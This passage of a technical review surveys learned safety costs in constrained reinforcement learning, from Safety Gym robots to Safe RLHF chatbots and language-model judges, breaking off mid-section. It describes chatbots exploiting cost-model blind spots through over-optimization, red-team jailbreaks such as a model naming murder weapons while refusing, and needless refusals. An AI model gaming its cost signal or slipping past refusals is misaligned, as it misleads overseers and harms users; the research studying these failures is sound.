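| Car Circle | 0.84% | 0.54% | 14.3 | 9.4 |
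| Blocked Swimmer | 3.91% | 0.01% | 22.6 | 16.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.42% | 0.06% | 2,787 | 2,113 |
| Hopper | 0.19% | 0.29% | 1,705 | 1,409 |
| Walker2d | 0.16% | 0.05% | 2,947 | 2,783 |

RLSF had fewer violations on four of the six tasks and earned less reward on all of them, as expected from a cost model that tends to overestimate costs. The true-cost figures come from the best of several runs, while the RLSF figures are averages over six runs, which may explain part of the difference in reward.

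On the harder Goal tasks from Safety Gym's successor, RLSF also came close to true-cost training. With a budget of 40, the Point robot had an average cost of 35.1 and a return of 24.7, compared with 34.2 and 26.2 under true-cost training. On the Push tasks, RLSF stayed within budget but got only about half as much reward as true-cost training. In both Goal and Push, however, the segments were one step long, because the robot touches obstacles only briefly. The evaluator therefore gave the exact cost of every state it was shown.

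That evaluator was a script that read the simulator's own cost function. The experiments show that a cost model can reconstruct a hand-written cost from coarse labels, but they did not test whether people would label as consistently or catch harms the programmers had missed. Chirra and colleagues list the lack of human evaluators as a limitation.

### Blame from a single verdict

RLSF still requires a known budget, but TraCeS (Low and Kumar, 2025) does not. It receives one label for an episode or part of one, indicating whether the total cost stayed within a budget hidden from the training system.

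After each step, a neural network estimates the probability that the episode so far is safe. The step's score is the estimate after it divided by the estimate before it. If the estimate stays at 0.9, the step scores 1 and is not penalized. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.36, the step scores 0.4. Multiplying all the scores gives the probability that the whole episode is safe. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which PPO-Lagrangian can handle like an ordinary total cost. Low and Kumar require about 90 percent of episodes to be safe. The method assumes that no later action can make an unsafe episode safe again.

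Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks with a hidden cost budget of 25, again with labels from a script. Its average true cost stayed within budget on all twelve. On the eight tasks in their main comparison, PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost exceeded the budget on three. TraCeS earned 79 to 99 percent of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on seven of the eight and more on the other. RLSF, which Low and Kumar also ran, had an average cost below 6 on five of the eight, so it left most of the budget unused. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labeled episodes or segments per task, which would be a lot of work for a human evaluator, even at one verdict each.

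The estimated cost usually peaks just after the total true cost passes the budget of 25, although earlier violations were just as harmful by that measure. This helps predict the label, which changes at exactly that point, but it means the cost model has learned the budget along with the harm. Someone who later wanted a budget of 10 would probably have to relabel the episodes, whereas with a separate cost function they would only have to change one number.

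### Rules written in words

People usually state prohibitions in words, and many prohibitions depend on what happened earlier. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator, which estimates costs from written rules. The team designed more than 200 rules of four types. Some limit how often the agent may touch something, and some forbid a sequence, such as stepping on lava after water. Others set a minimum distance from a hazard, and the rest give the agent a stock of health points that each hazard reduces.

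In the translator, a language model turns the rule into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the agent's history of observations and actions. Training moves the two lists closer together if the history breaks the rule and further apart otherwise. When their similarity passes a threshold, the translator assigns a cost of 1. Before that point, another network assigns smaller costs to steps that bring a violation closer. Under a rule against touching lava more than eight times, for example, the eighth touch got the highest cost so far, because one more would break the rule.

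The translator judged 98 percent of test cases correctly and caught 98 percent of violations, but about one in five of its alarms was false. Dong and colleagues randomly split pairs of rules and histories into training and test sets, so a test rule may also have appeared in training. They produced the training pairs with a program that analyzed the agent's behavior and filled in sentence templates. Programmers therefore still had to define what counted as breaking each type of rule.

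Agents trained on the translator's costs broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true cost, by a factor of up to four. The true cost arrived only when a violation ended the episode, so it gave the agent little information about which earlier steps had been risky. When the smaller early costs were removed from the translator's output, agents trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true cost. A less accurate signal can therefore be better for training if it arrives sooner.

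Dong and colleagues also tested the translator outside its training environment. They trained it in a 12-by-12 grid with patches of lava, water and grass, then used it without further training to supply costs in LavaWall, where a wall of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its reward. They plot the violation rate and describe it as low and comparable to that of an agent trained on the true cost. Because lava was already a hazard in training and the task was still to collect the reward, the test shows that the translator can recognize a familiar danger in a new arrangement.

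### When a learned constraint survives a move

Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with one simulated robot, Point, and then used it unchanged to train another, the four-legged Doggo, on the same task. The model's inputs left out information about the robot's own body. In the Circle task, Doggo had a violation rate of 0.18 percent and a return of 2.0 when trained with the transferred cost, compared with 0.63 percent and 2.7 with the true cost. In the Goal task, which had a budget of 40, its average cost was 37 when trained with the transferred cost and 41 with the true cost. These figures are averages over three runs, and returns were low under either cost.

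*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows when this kind of transfer is guaranteed to be safe. The paper studies inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers a cost from an expert's behavior instead of from labels. If an otherwise optimal expert passes up an action that would have earned more reward, that action must be forbidden.

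A simpler method is to find a correction to the reward that makes the expert's behavior optimal, and then train without any constraint. This needs less data, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the bounds that Yue and colleagues compare, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000. But a correction that works in one environment can fail in another.

Suppose a short path earns a reward of 2 but crosses a forbidden state, while a safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path. A reward correction of −1.5 in the forbidden state explains this choice, because it lowers the short path's total to 0.5. In a new environment, the short path earns 2.5 and the safe path 0.5. The same correction lowers the short path's total only to 1, which is still more than 0.5, so the agent crosses the forbidden state. The correction was large enough only for the old rewards.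 A constraint with a budget of zero rules out the forbidden state whatever the rewards are.

Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred cost keeps the agent out of forbidden states in the new environment under these assumptions:

- The budget is zero.
- Both environments have the same finite set of states and actions, although the rewards and the effects of actions may differ.
- The expert in the original environment is optimal under the constraint.
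- The forbidden regions of the two environments overlap, and the guarantee covers only the overlap.

The guarantee requires a budget of zero, because with any larger budget the agent may visit any state some of the time. A zero budget removes the slack that ordinary multiplier methods rely on. Even with a larger budget, the inferred cost holds up better than a correction when rewards change. The guarantee is also restricted to the overlap, so a state that is dangerous only in the new environment gets no protection. This restriction matters even more for a general-purpose agent.

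Another theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses when it moves to the second environment. It assumes that the true constraints are the same in both environments, that actions have similar effects, and that the agent has some chance of reaching every permitted state.

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four small grid worlds. They then changed the worlds so that the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time instead of 5, and raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents using the old reward corrections entered forbidden cells, while the costs of agents using the inferred cost functions fell to zero. This supports part of the 2019 conjecture, that separating costs from rewards makes safety requirements easier to transfer.

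When a new danger appears outside the overlap, someone has to supply new evidence. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) tests this in a grid of 25 rooms that the agent sees as short text descriptions. A second danger zone appeared partway through training, and the agent continued to learn from new examples of safe and unsafe routes. Its violations rose from 0.83 to 1.52 per episode, while those of an agent with no constraint rose from 1.76 to 2.59. The learned constraint was a table with one number for each room and direction, so the experiment provides little evidence about constraints in natural language.

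They also trained a small language model, DistilBERT, which never entered a danger zone but reached the goal in only 20 percent of episodes. With a hand-written constraint, the same model succeeded in 90 percent of episodes and averaged fewer than 0.1 violations. The absence of violations is therefore weak evidence, as it was for Doggo in Safety Gym.

### Agents that adapt under a budget

A policy trained with an exact cost can still be unsafe in new surroundings. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots with depth cameras to walk or drive down a corridor without touching its walls. They then replaced the walls with poles or moving human figures. Without further training, the robots' average cost was between 3.1 and 5.5 in three of the four combinations of robot and obstacle. In the fourth, the Point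 robot among poles, it was 1,000, compared with 0.4 for a robot trained there from the start. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the robot must have been touching a pole almost constantly. Further training in the new corridor worked well, and the pretrained Doggo robots had a far lower total cost there than robots trained from scratch.

Safe in-context reinforcement learning aims to make this adjustment without changing the network. The policy takes a record of its earlier attempts at a task as input, and a well-trained policy uses that record to do better on the next attempt. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCARED, a method in which the policy also receives the budget. During training, a single multiplier penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget.

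In one test, the agent moves on a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles and observes only its own position. Goals and obstacles lie mostly near the center in training and near the edge in testing. Over repeated episodes in the test grids, return rose and cost fell, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. In another test, simulated runners had to stay within speed limits they had not encountered in training.

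In all of these tests, the agent receives the exact cost of each action in the new task right after taking it. On the grid, this feedback is the only way to discover an obstacle, so the agent must step on some obstacles to find out where they are. SCARED therefore shows that a policy can adapt quickly to a cost it observes, but not that it can recognize harm without such feedback.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, go further and adjust a multiplier while the agent works on the new task. They first train a network to imitate the recorded behavior of a teacher that explores while the budget allows and then exploits what it has found. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action. The multiplier starts at zero and follows the usual update rule after each episode. A higher multiplier makes actions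 with a high predicted cost less likely. The multiplier's update also depends on the true cost of each episode.

Adding the multiplier and cost prediction lowered average cost in all five environments and final return in four. But in four of the five, the agent still exceeded its budget in 14 to 18 percent of episodes. For a simulated four-legged runner, the share of episodes over budget fell from 36 to 18 percent, but the average overrun in those episodes rose from about 6 to 12. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an agent's average cost along with how often and by how much it exceeds its budget.

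### New layouts, new tasks and new harms

Researchers use "transfer" for changes of very different sizes. A new layout keeps the goal and the kind of harm but changes where things are, what they look like or how the agent moves. A new task gives the agent a different goal under the same prohibition. A new kind of harm is one that was not listed. All the transfer experiments in this section tested new layouts in this broad sense, and TraCeS was not tested for transfer.

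| Study | What changed | Source of the cost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | The robot's body | Cost model, unchanged |
| Dong and colleagues | The arrangement of the lava | Translator, unchanged |
| Yue and colleagues | The size of the reward and the randomness of movement | Cost inferred earlier from an expert |
| Chua and colleagues | A second danger zone | New demonstrations |
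| Knight and Achiam | The shape and movement of obstacles | Hand-written cost |
| Moeini and colleagues | Positions of goals and obstacles, or speed limits | True cost after every action |
| Kwon and colleagues | Positions of goals and obstacles, or speed limits | True cost after every action |

Moeini and colleagues call each new arrangement a new task, but the agent still has to reach a goal without touching obstacles. Yue and colleagues' theory covers new tasks, since it allows any new reward function on the same states, but their experiments only increased the reward at an existing goal. A direct test of the 2019 conjecture would train a cost model on Goal, which has no box, and use it unchanged in Push, where the robot has to push one. The model would have to assign a cost to hitting a pillar but not to touching the box.

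No study tested a new kind of harm. When a script supplies the labels, it marks as unsafe only what the hand-written cost already lists, so the labels can't include harms that the programmer didn't foresee. A human evaluator could object to such harms, which is the best reason to expect learned costs to cover more than written ones. But the evaluator has to see the harm happen, and to save labor, RLSF shows only episodes with enough states that differ from those already shown. It measures that difference from the robot's own observations, so if the robot starts to break something its sensors don't register, the evaluator may never see the episode.

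## Safe RLHF: a harm budget for chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer is easier to inspect than a robot's behavior because an evaluator can read all of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already relies on people judging answers. They compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The objective also penalizes the chatbot for drifting too far from its initial behavior, because optimizing only for the score tends to ruin the writing.

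A single reward model has to score usefulness and safety together, though the two often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Offering advice follows the request better, but refusing is safer, so an evaluator who has to pick one winner must decide how to weigh safety against usefulness. Dai and colleagues asked for the two judgments separately and made harmlessness a constraint. As far as they know, they were the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF.

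### Two rankings and a label

The labeling procedure comes from a dataset by the same research group, described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). An evaluator first checks a prompt and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, theft, privacy violations, self-harm and child abuse. The answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The evaluator then ranks several answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe answers must rank as less harmful than unsafe ones.

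Evaluators agree more about whether an answer is safe than about how answers rank on harmlessness. In the larger release of BeaverTails, which covers 99,734 different prompt-answer pairs, they agreed on the safe/unsafe label 82 percent of the time and on the harmlessness ranking 61 percent of the time. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately does improve agreement. In their own data, Dai and colleagues found 69 percent agreement on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when evaluators gave one overall preference.

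### How the label fixes the zero point

The cost model gives each answer a number, and higher numbers mean more harm. For a pair of answers to one prompt, let C₁ be the cost of the answer that evaluators ranked as more harmful and C₂ the cost of the other. Let s₁ and s₂ be +1 for an answer labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

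Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, and it is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost.

The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so costs of 3 and 1 fit a comparison as well as costs of −1 and −3. The ranking can't show whether both answers are acceptable or neither is. Since both answers belong to the same prompt, the costs could also shift by a different amount for each prompt without affecting the fit, and an average over prompts would then mean very little.

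The other two terms remove this freedom. They are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones. If both answers in the example are safe, these terms add about 4.4 to the loss at costs of 3 and 1, but about 0.4 at −1 and −3. This makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. Dai and colleagues interpret the label as one more comparison, against an imaginary answer with a cost of zero.

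In the conference version of the paper, Dai and colleagues (2024) also trained a cost model without the label terms. It ranked 69.5 percent of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4 percent of the safety labels, little better than guessing. The model trained with the label terms ranked 74.5 percent of pairs correctly and matched 95.6 percent of the labels.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and trained the chatbot with PPO-Lagrangian. Unlike the costs in Safety Gym, these costs can be negative, so the multiplier can fall even when the budget is zero. But because the limit applies only to the average, a very safe answer can offset a harmful one.

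### Three rounds of training

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. In each round, the current chatbot answered a set of prompts, evaluators labeled the answers, and Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models, then the chatbot itself. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. The budget was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

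Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the latest chatbot themselves, a practice known as red-teaming. They added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original prompts had not revealed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Of these, from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labeled answer pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
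| Pairs with both answers unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost model's accuracy on rankings | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On a separate set of test prompts, human evaluators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. In direct comparisons, they put Beaver-v3 ahead by 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 238-point lead means winning about 80 percent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness. Constrained training made the chatbot both safer and more useful, whereas most robots in Safety Gym lost a lot of reward. However, Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, with plenty of room to improve on both.

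### Why one cost model was not enough

A cost model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, and training the chatbot changes its answers. If a harmful answer is useful and the cost model wrongly scores it as safe, the chatbot is rewarded for it without being penalized for the harm, so training favors the harmful answers that the cost model misses. When this goes far enough, the measured cost keeps falling while actual harm levels off or even rises, which is known as over-optimization. The penalty on drift slows this process. Dai and colleagues measured drift from the chatbot as it was at the start of each round, so it could move further over three rounds than in one, with fresh labels along the way.

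Red-teaming found several ways around the training. Beaver-v1 refused to name an ideal murder weapon but described suitable ones while explaining its refusal. It also wrote a program that used a person's race to decide whether they would make a good government official. Other attacks asked the chatbot to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Most of these harms were already covered by the 14 categories, and only the form of the request was new.

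A successful attack can have two causes. The training prompts may have included nothing like the attack, so the chatbot was never penalized for that kind of answer. Or the chatbot may have given such answers in training, and the cost model scored them too low. Dai and colleagues do not separate the two causes, though they could have by testing the first cost model on the second round's answers. The drop in label accuracy from 96 to 85 percent doesn't show which cause was responsible, because each figure describes a new cost model tested on its own round's data. It does suggest that the later answers were harder to classify.

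Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They scored Alpaca-7B and a published Safe RLHF chatbot with both the first-round cost model and GPT-4. The share of answers rated safe rose from 44 percent for Alpaca-7B to 91 percent for the chatbot under the cost model, and from 24 to 51 percent under GPT-4. Part of the difference is unrelated to over-optimization, since the two evaluations used partly different prompts and GPT-4's figure was already lower before training. Still, training removed 83 percent of unsafe answers by the cost model's ratings, but only 36 percent by GPT-4's.

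If the cost model needs new labels whenever the policy changes much, labeling becomes a recurring expense. Each round of Safe RLHF took more than 30,000 comparisons of short answers. Judging an agent's work takes longer, because one episode may contain hundreds of actions.

### What a chatbot doesn't have to deal with

Safe RLHF works with one prompt and one answer at a time, and Dai and colleagues list the lack of longer conversations as a limitation. The cost model evaluates the finished answer and assigns the whole cost to the answer's last token. One answer has no effect on the next prompt, so mistakes can't build on each other as they do when an agent works on the same files for an hour.

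Training is also much safer for a chatbot than for an agent, because a dangerous answer written during training reaches only the evaluators and the scoring models. A chatbot can usually refuse a request, and refusing is usually safe. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may cause more damage than one that finishes the job.

Finally, the evaluator can judge most of the listed harms, such as hate speech or instructions for theft, from the text alone. But the sentence "I have removed the old files" fits none of the 14 categories, and the evaluator can't tell from it whether the deletion did any harm.

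### A confidence test before release

An average over a limited sample can come out below the budget by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a test at the end of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the chatbot on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a safety margin to the average cost. The chatbot then answers the m reserved prompts, and the method computes an upper bound on its true average cost:

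upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a factor from Student's t-distribution that depends on the accepted error rate δ. HC-RLHF returns the chatbot if this bound is within the budget, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. It can return an over-budget chatbot only if the bound falls below the true average, which has a probability of at most δ if the sample average is normally distributed.

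With δ set to 10 percent, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model and saw no failures. The true failure rate is therefore below about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, just under the promised limit of 10 percent. They also tried five budgets from 0 down to −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

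The guarantee covers the cost model's score, which may differ from the actual harm. Chittepu and colleagues also left the label terms out of the loss, so the cost model isn't trained to place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Even with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, we can therefore infer little about how many answers are safe. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, but Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

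### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the moving multiplier, which makes training less stable and meets the budget only on average over training. They replace it with a large fixed weight λ that applies only when the average cost C(π) exceeds the budget d:

maximize R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d)

A policy that exceeds the budget by ε loses λε. It can't gain more than the full range of possible rewards, so setting λ to that range divided by ε rules out any overrun larger than ε. This holds for the best policy under the objective, which training may not find. A small ε requires a huge λ, and in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate one. Their constraint also still applies to the average over all answers.

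A fixed weight can also be applied without retraining the chatbot's network. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best multiplier, λ, from a small set of prompts. The chatbot writes several answers, and the program returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. This performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the network. A developer can change the budget by recalculating only λ, but the estimate may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those used to calculate it.

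Pandit and colleagues also criticize the Safe RLHF cost model for reacting to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The cost model gave an unsafe rating to an answer that said this takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The researchers trained their own cost model using only safe/unsafe labels, on 2,500 examples that include harmless answers with sensitive words. It scored 0.91 on XSTest, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, while the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07.

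They attribute the problem to the comparisons in the old loss. Five answers produce ten comparisons but have only five labels, so they argue that the ranking could push a safe answer's score above zero. This argument counts each label once, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so there are two label terms for each ranking term. Dai and colleagues had also tried a plain safety classifier as the cost signal, and it reduced harm much less than their cost model did. Better training examples may therefore explain more of the improvement than the change of loss.

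Some of the measurements are also hard to reconcile. In a test by Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model accepted 9.4 percent of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF chatbot, while Peng and colleagues found that it accepted 91 percent. The two tests used different prompts. Pandit and colleagues also converted the original unbounded costs to a scale from 0 to 1, which may explain part of the difference.

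In the main result, the new chatbot safely answered 106 of 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a chatbot's training. Safe RLHF safely answered only 22. But the new cost model used to judge the answers had also been used to train the new chatbot. Human evaluators saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, they found the new chatbot less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF less harmful 455 times, with 40 ties.

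### A limit on every answer

Peng and colleagues address what they call "safety compensation", where safe answers offset harmful ones in the average cost. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the chatbot meets a budget of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The average in this example is then 2.5, and it can only reach zero if no answer has a positive cost.

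During training, the method uses cost to separate each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. Safe answers affect only the helpfulness objective, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for making them even safer. Unsafe answers also incur the penalty. Because the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, the penalty's weight can only rise, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

They trained two models against the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF. The table shows the share of answers that each judge rated safe.

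| Starting model | Judge | Before training | Safe RLHF | Rectified Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

The stricter constraint made answers safer according to both judges. On both models, its answers also received higher helpfulness scores from the reward model than Safe RLHF's did. But GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe. A limit on every answer prevents safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it cannot correct an answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

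### Constraints inside the network

All the methods so far score finished answers. Chen and colleagues instead apply their learned constraints while the chatbot is writing. At each word fragment, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Their method learns linear limits on features of this representation from examples labeled safe or unsafe. The limits enclose a safe region with flat sides, called a polytope. If the representation leaves the region, the method looks for the smallest change that brings it back inside, and the model uses the altered representation to pick its next word fragment.

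The method does not require retraining the language model, and it does not set an average harm budget. Chen and colleagues tested it on nine kinds of attack, after training it on examples of the three most effective kinds for each model. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.9 to 0.3 percent on Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, Ministral-8B sometimes produced incoherent text under attack, so its low rate may partly reflect useless answers.

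In the paper's tests on Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural network classified the test examples more accurately than the polytope (97 percent against 91) but was worse at steering the model away from harm. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well any learned constraint works once a program starts changing the model's behavior to satisfy it.

### Harms missing from the labels

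None of these studies removed a category of harm from the training labels and then tested whether the chatbot still avoided it. Dai and colleagues wrote test prompts for the same 14 categories their evaluators had used. Chittepu and colleagues used eight familiar categories, such as crime, insults and privacy. Pandit and colleagues tested new jailbreak prompts, and Chen and colleagues tested new kinds of attack. These experiments show that a learned constraint can detect a known harm in a new form, much as the robot experiments showed that it can detect lava in a new place.

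BeaverTails would make the missing experiment fairly easy, because its evaluators marked each category separately. A researcher could remove every example marked as animal abuse, train a cost model on the rest and then use it to train a chatbot on prompts that invite cruelty to animals. The chatbot might still learn to avoid such cruelty. The Safe RLHF cost model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so it may connect cruelty to animals with the violence against people that remains in its labels. The choice of category would matter. Hate speech and discrimination often occur in the same answers, so removing only one would leave many similar examples and make the test too easy.

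## Using an existing model to score harm

A developer can avoid most of the human labeling that Safe RLHF needed by asking an existing language model whether each answer is harmful and using the reply as the cost. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tried this on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The obvious method barely reduced harm, and Han found two causes and fixed both.

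Han trained the small Qwen3-VL-2B. Its 120 harmful training prompts often hid their intent in a picture. For example, the image might name a crime while the text asked only for the steps of "this activity". Han chose prompts that the untrained model sometimes answered harmfully and sometimes not, because the algorithm learns by comparing answers. Another 200 prompts looked risky but were harmless.

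Han used a separate model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the scorer and left it unchanged. Following *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026), Han asked it yes/no questions and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". For harmful prompts, the question was whether the answer gave substantive, actionable help. For harmless prompts, the questions were whether the answer was a refusal and whether it was useful. The scorer received the request and the answer but not the image.

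Han set two budgets of 10 percent, one for harmful help and one for needless refusal, each with its own multiplier.

### The right order and the wrong average

The training algorithm compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt to improve the policy, so more harmful answers need higher scores. It also compares the average score with the budget to update the multiplier, so the average has to match the actual rate of harm. A scorer can rank answers perfectly and still get the average wrong. For example, if one answer in ten is harmful, and the scorer gives that answer 0.6 and the others 0.3, the ranking is correct but the average score is 0.33 instead of the true rate of 0.10.

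Researchers usually judge scorers by how well they rank answers. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one. Qwen3.5-4B did well on this measure, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on labeled training answers. But on harmless prompts its average refusal score was 0.18, while the labeled refusal rate was 0.02, which gives a mean bias of 0.16.

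Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, has a similar weakness. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks of misbehavior such as deception and privacy violations. With one generic question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886. Its probabilities were accurate when pooled over all the benchmarks, but within a single benchmark the average probability typically differed from the true rate of misbehavior by 12.5 percentage points. The pooled accuracy doesn't help a developer who trains on one kind of task, because the error for that task remains.

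### Where the multiplier settles

Han's Proposition 1 describes what a biased average does to the constraint. Let h be the true rate of harm and b the scorer's mean bias, so that the average score is h + b. With a budget of d, each update changes the multiplier in proportion to h + b − d, and the program keeps the multiplier between zero and a cap, which Han set at 10. If the multiplier settles somewhere between these limits, the change must be zero:

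h + b = d, and therefore h = d − b

The true rate of harm equals the budget minus the scorer's mean bias. If the scorer underestimates the rate by 3 percentage points on average, a 10 percent budget results in a true rate of 13 percent.

The multiplier can also settle at either limit. It stays at the cap if the average score there is still at or above the budget, a state Han calls saturated. The cap then determines how strongly the constraint acts, and the budget no longer matters. Han's refusal budget was heading for this state because its effective target was 0.10 − 0.16, or −6 percent, which no policy can reach. In one run, the refusal multiplier had risen to 2.8 when training stopped after 80 steps, although the model needlessly refused only 2 percent of the time. This pressure against refusing also weakened the harm budget, since refusing is often the right answer to a harmful request.

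At the other limit, the multiplier stays at zero, and the constraint is inactive, if the average score is within budget without any penalty. A policy that gives harmful help 20 percent of the time appears to meet a 10 percent budget if the scorer underestimates that rate by 15 percentage points.

Han tested these predictions by raising Jev's probabilities to a power, which changes their average but not their ranking. An exponent of 0.3 inflates a score of 0.1 to 0.5, and an exponent of 3 deflates it to 0.001. Only the penalty and the multiplier used the altered scores. With inflated scores, both multipliers rose to the cap in all three runs. With deflated scores, both returned to zero, and harm on new prompts was 12.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent with the original scores and 11.0 percent without a budget.

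### False alarms and misses

For a scorer that only answers yes or no, the mean bias follows from two error rates. Let f be the share of harmless answers that it flags and m the share of harmful answers that it misses. The average score is then h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same formula for judges that mark answers right or wrong. Subtracting h gives the bias:

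b = (1 − h)f − hm

Setting the average score equal to the budget gives the rate at which the multiplier settles:

h = (d − f) / (1 − m − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for recovering a true rate from a judge's verdicts. Here, the budget takes the place of the reported rate. The correction assumes that the error rates stay the same as the policy changes. If f is larger than the budget, even a policy that never does harm exceeds the budget.

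The same budget can therefore impose very different constraints depending on the scorer. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tests Jev and four language models on 5,219 records of software agents' work. The largest collection, MCPHunt, concerns agents that move data where it should not go. The error rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that the paper reports for MCPHunt.

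| Scorer | Harm missed | False alarms | Effect of a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 31% | 17% | No policy can meet it |
| GLM-5.2 | 69% | 2% | Allows about 27% true harm |

About a fifth of these records contain harm. If GLM-5.2 were the scorer, a policy that behaved this way would already appear to be within budget, so its multiplier would fall to zero.

False-alarm rates above 10 percent are common. *AICompanionBench* (2026) reports them for 16 of 20 language models judging conversations with AI companions, with rates across all 20 ranging from 3 to 90 percent.

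A judge's error rate can also change with the answers it judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack, the model or the topic changed. The test used only answers that another judge had already flagged, which removed many easy cases, so the four judges probably do better in ordinary use. But constrained training also changes the answers, as it did in Safe RLHF, so it could change a judge's error rate.

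### Why standard GRPO cancels the multiplier

Han trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer.

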